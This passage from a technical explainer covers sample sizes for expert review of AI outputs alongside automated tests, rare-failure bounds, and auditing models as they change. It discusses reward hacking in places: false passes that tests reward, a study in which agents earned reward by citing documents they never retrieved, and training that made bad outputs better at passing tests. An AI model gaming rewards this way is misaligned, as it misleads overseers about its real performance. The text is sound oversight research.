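Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, worked out how many reviews a study needs when an AI judge rates every case. The answer depends on *R*², the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the cheap scores predict. The next table uses Kim's formula to find how many reviews are as informative as 200 expert reviews without cheap scores:

| *R*² | 400 cheap scores | 2,000 cheap scores | Unlimited cheap scores |
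| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.45 | 142 | 116 | 110 |
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 67 | 44 | 40 |

The last column, 200 × (1 − *R*²), is the minimum number of expert reviews, no matter how many cheap scores the developer collects. The tests in the running example agree with the experts on 92% of outputs, but their *R*² is only about 0.45. Agreement is a poor guide to *R*² because a program that accepted every output would agree with the experts 84% of the time and have an *R*² of zero. A developer has to estimate *R*² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the developer will plan too few reviews.

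Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, give an example in which the best weight for the cheap scores is zero even though they contain information. The scores are high for both very good and very bad cases and low for ordinary ones, so they have no overall correlation with quality. Using them only for the upper half of the cases, where a high score does mean high quality, reduces the variance by up to 16%. Xu and Sun add that the weighted method's gains have often been small in practice.

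### Reviewing where the scores are least reliable

The developer may know that the tests are less reliable for some prompts than for others. For each output, let *u* be the expected squared difference between the expert's verdict and the tests' score. If both are always 0 or 1, *u* is the chance that they disagree. An output reviewed with probability π adds an amount proportional to *u*/π to the variance of the estimate. For a fixed number of reviews, the total is smallest when *u*/π² is the same for every output, so π should be proportional to √*u*.

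Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs answer hard prompts and the rest answer easy ones:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Tests disagree with experts | 3% | 28% |
| Reviews at a single rate | 160 | 40 |
| Reviews in proportion to √*u* | 113 | 87 |

The tests are about nine times as likely to be wrong on hard prompts, so experts should review those outputs about three times as often. This lowers the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.7, which would take 268 reviews if all outputs were reviewed at the same rate.

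The developer can't just average the 200 verdicts afterwards, though. Suppose the tests are too generous by 24 points on hard prompts and 1.5 points on easy ones, or 6 points overall. Hard prompts now make up 43% of the reviews instead of 20%, so the plain average of the differences is about −11 points, which gives an estimate of 79% instead of 84%. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that this kind of bias can remain even with an unlimited number of reviews. Inverse-probability weighting, as in the scaled penalties, corrects the bias. It requires the developer to record each output's chance of review and keep every chance above zero.

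Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, extended the square-root rule to cases where the number of cheap scores is also a choice. If the developer uses a single review rate, and a test run costs a thousandth as much as a review, the best rate in the running example is about 4%, or one review for every 26 outputs. They tested both kinds of rule on comparisons between two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The stronger rater was itself an AI model, which voted ten times on each comparison. The square-root rule needed about 40% of the budget that the stronger rater alone would have needed to estimate how often GPT-4 won to within a typical error of 5 points. On a question-answering dataset with human verdicts, varying the review rate did little better than using a single rate, partly because the developer has to guess *u* and the guesses were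 poor.

Other studies report widely differing savings. Ao and colleagues cut total cost by 48–50% relative to a single review rate, in synthetic tests of finding the best of several systems. Kim found savings of at most 13% when the cheap scores were very reliable for one type of case (an *R*² of 0.8) and nearly useless for the other (0.1), and barely 2% when the gap was moderate. A developer without good evidence about where the cheap evaluator fails loses little by choosing cases for expert review at random.

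### Measuring and correcting call for different reviews

The rule that measures best can send experts to different outputs than the rule that best stops reward hacking. Suppose the developer knows roughly, from earlier reviews, how often passes are false in groups of four outputs, and has replaced each pass's score of 1 with the output's estimated chance of being good. If that chance is *c*, then *u* is *c*(1 − *c*).

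| Passes in the group | Chance that a pass is false | Relative review rate for measurement, √*u* | Advantage of an unreviewed false pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.30 | 0 |

A lone pass is the least informative output to review, because the expert will almost certainly reject it and the estimate already allows for that. But it is also the output that most needs review in training, so Li and colleagues start with it, while Nazmus Sakib and colleagues, who want precision, don't. This conflict depends on what the developer already knows. If the developer has only the raw score of 1, *u* for a lone pass is 0.95, and both rules would send experts to review it.

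Reviews that follow Li's order also can't measure the overall rate of false passes, because groups that the rule skips have no chance of review. The developer therefore keeps a few random reviews for those groups. If the developer reviews five of 115 skipped passes at random, each false pass found counts as 23 in the estimate.

### When the experts find nothing

Suppose experts review 300 outputs and all of them are good. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent reviews is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. This drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

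$$r \le \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 clean reviews the limit is 1%. Finding a failure raises it, to about 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two.

| Clean reviews | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expert time, at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 hours |

The reviews in the last row would take about two and a half years of full-time work, and adding test scores does little to shorten that. A prediction-powered estimate corrects the test scores using the differences experts find between those scores and their own judgments. Even if they find none, the developer still has to allow for differences they missed.

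*HERALD* (2026) tested whether certain tricks could earn reward from a scoring system for AI agents that search for documents and cite them. Citing a document that doesn't exist succeeded in none of 593 questions, which the paper reports as an upper limit of 0.50% and warns against reading as zero. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of failure, since citing a real document that the agent had never retrieved succeeded in 4.3% to 6.7% of cases, depending on how the attacker chose the document.

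Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, makes a stronger claim, that better models are harder to audit. Jason Wang, an independent researcher, studied calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. If ε is the model's error rate, δ is how precisely the auditor wants to know the calibration error, and the mismatch changes smoothly with confidence, the number of labelled cases grows like

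$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta^3}$$

leaving out constants. If the auditor wants a precision equal to the error rate itself, this becomes 1/ε². Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% then multiplies the labels by 100. The growth comes from the demand for precision, however. With δ fixed at 5 points, the same formula gives a tenth as many labels for the better model, because rare errors add less noise. Wang also finds that an auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test needs only about 1/ε labels when δ equals ε.

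A lower false-pass rate also takes more reviews to estimate, though the number grows less steeply than in Wang's proof. Estimating a small rate *r* with a standard error half its size takes about 4/*r* reviews, which is about 50 for a rate of 8% and 40,000 for 0.01%. Wang's proof concerns calibration error and doesn't apply directly to false passes.

### Many small failures or one disaster

Random reviews after the fact work well when each failure does little harm. Suppose 1% of outputs begin to fail in a new way, and experts review 2% of outputs once they are in use. As with false passes in training, the experts will catch one after about 50 failures. If each failure costs $100 to fix, the loss is $5,000, and the developer can then retrain the model. If each failure wipes out a hospital's records, even one is too many, and there is a 98% chance that the experts won't review the first.

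Paul Christiano drew this distinction in a 2021 post, *Low-stakes alignment*. He called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain. A developer can then sample decisions at random, judge them afterwards and train on the verdicts, because a problem can't do much damage before retraining corrects it. The false passes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* are low-stakes in this sense as long as they stay in training. No single one mattered, though together they made up 8.8% of the rewarded outputs under the ordinary tests.

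For disasters, the number of reviews is as much of a problem as their timing. A random sample that contains no disasters offers almost no reassurance about a failure that must never happen. If a model produces 10 million outputs a year, 30,000 reviews that find no disasters are still consistent with up to 1,000 disasters a year. Lowering that limit to one a year would take 30 million reviews, three times the model's yearly output.

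A developer can instead require expert review of only the outputs that could do serious harm, before those outputs take effect. If 500 of the 10 million outputs contain a command that deletes records, experts can approve or reject all 500. The audit probability for these outputs is 100%, but the filter that selects them must identify every dangerous output. A random sample of the remaining outputs can help to test the filter, because any deletion command in that sample is one the filter missed.

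### Measuring again as the model changes

An estimate of how often the tests are wrong applies only to the model whose outputs were reviewed. Suppose that, after more training, the tests accept 94% of outputs instead of 90%, but the share that really works has fallen from 84% to 80% because false passes have risen from 7% of outputs to 15%. Subtracting the old 6-point gap gives an estimate of 88%. A more refined correction, based on the tests' old acceptance rates of 98.8% for good outputs and 43.8% for bad ones, gives 91%. Both estimates are too high because training has made the model better at producing bad outputs that the tests accept. Another 200 random reviews, this time of the new outputs, would find about 30 false passes instead of 14 and give an estimate close to 80%, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

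*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies the same problem when one AI judge grades several agents. It cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of attempts but only 18–48% in the longest third. An agent that works in longer steps will therefore look worse than it is. In the paper's simulation of four agents, a correction based on a single set of error rates was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials.

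In a separate test with 48 types of attempt, Ameur and colleagues reused error rates they had estimated for each type. The average error was 18.8 points with 600 old labels and 7.7 points with 4,800. When experts instead labelled a random 12% of each agent's own attempts, it was between 1.8 and 2.0 points. These results come from partly simulated data and assume that the human labels are right. Ameur and colleagues also don't report how many attempts the 12% was taken from, so the number of reviews is unknown. As the 2% example shows, precision depends mainly on that number and hardly at all on the share of outputs reviewed.

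An ordinary 95% interval is reliable if the developer calculates it once, but not if they recalculate it after every output and stop when the answer looks clear. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary intervals recalculated up to 3,000 times contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Wider intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5% of runs. Their guarantee holds only while the model stays unchanged, so strictly the count starts again after every update.

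A developer can freeze the model at intervals and run a full measurement each time. In a 40-update run, four rounds of 200 reviews take about 130 hours at ten minutes per review. Alternatively, the developer can pool a few random reviews from every update, but this gives an average over several versions of the model and reacts late to a sudden change. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a platform can reduce such random sampling when it ranks models with the help of an AI judge. A better judge reduces the amount of random sampling needed, but sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect.

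The developer kept five random reviews per update for the skipped groups, which adds up to 50 over ten updates. If all 50 are clean, the false-pass rate in those groups averaged at most about 6% over the ten updates. A rate of zero for nine updates and 30% in the last would average only 3%, which is within that limit.
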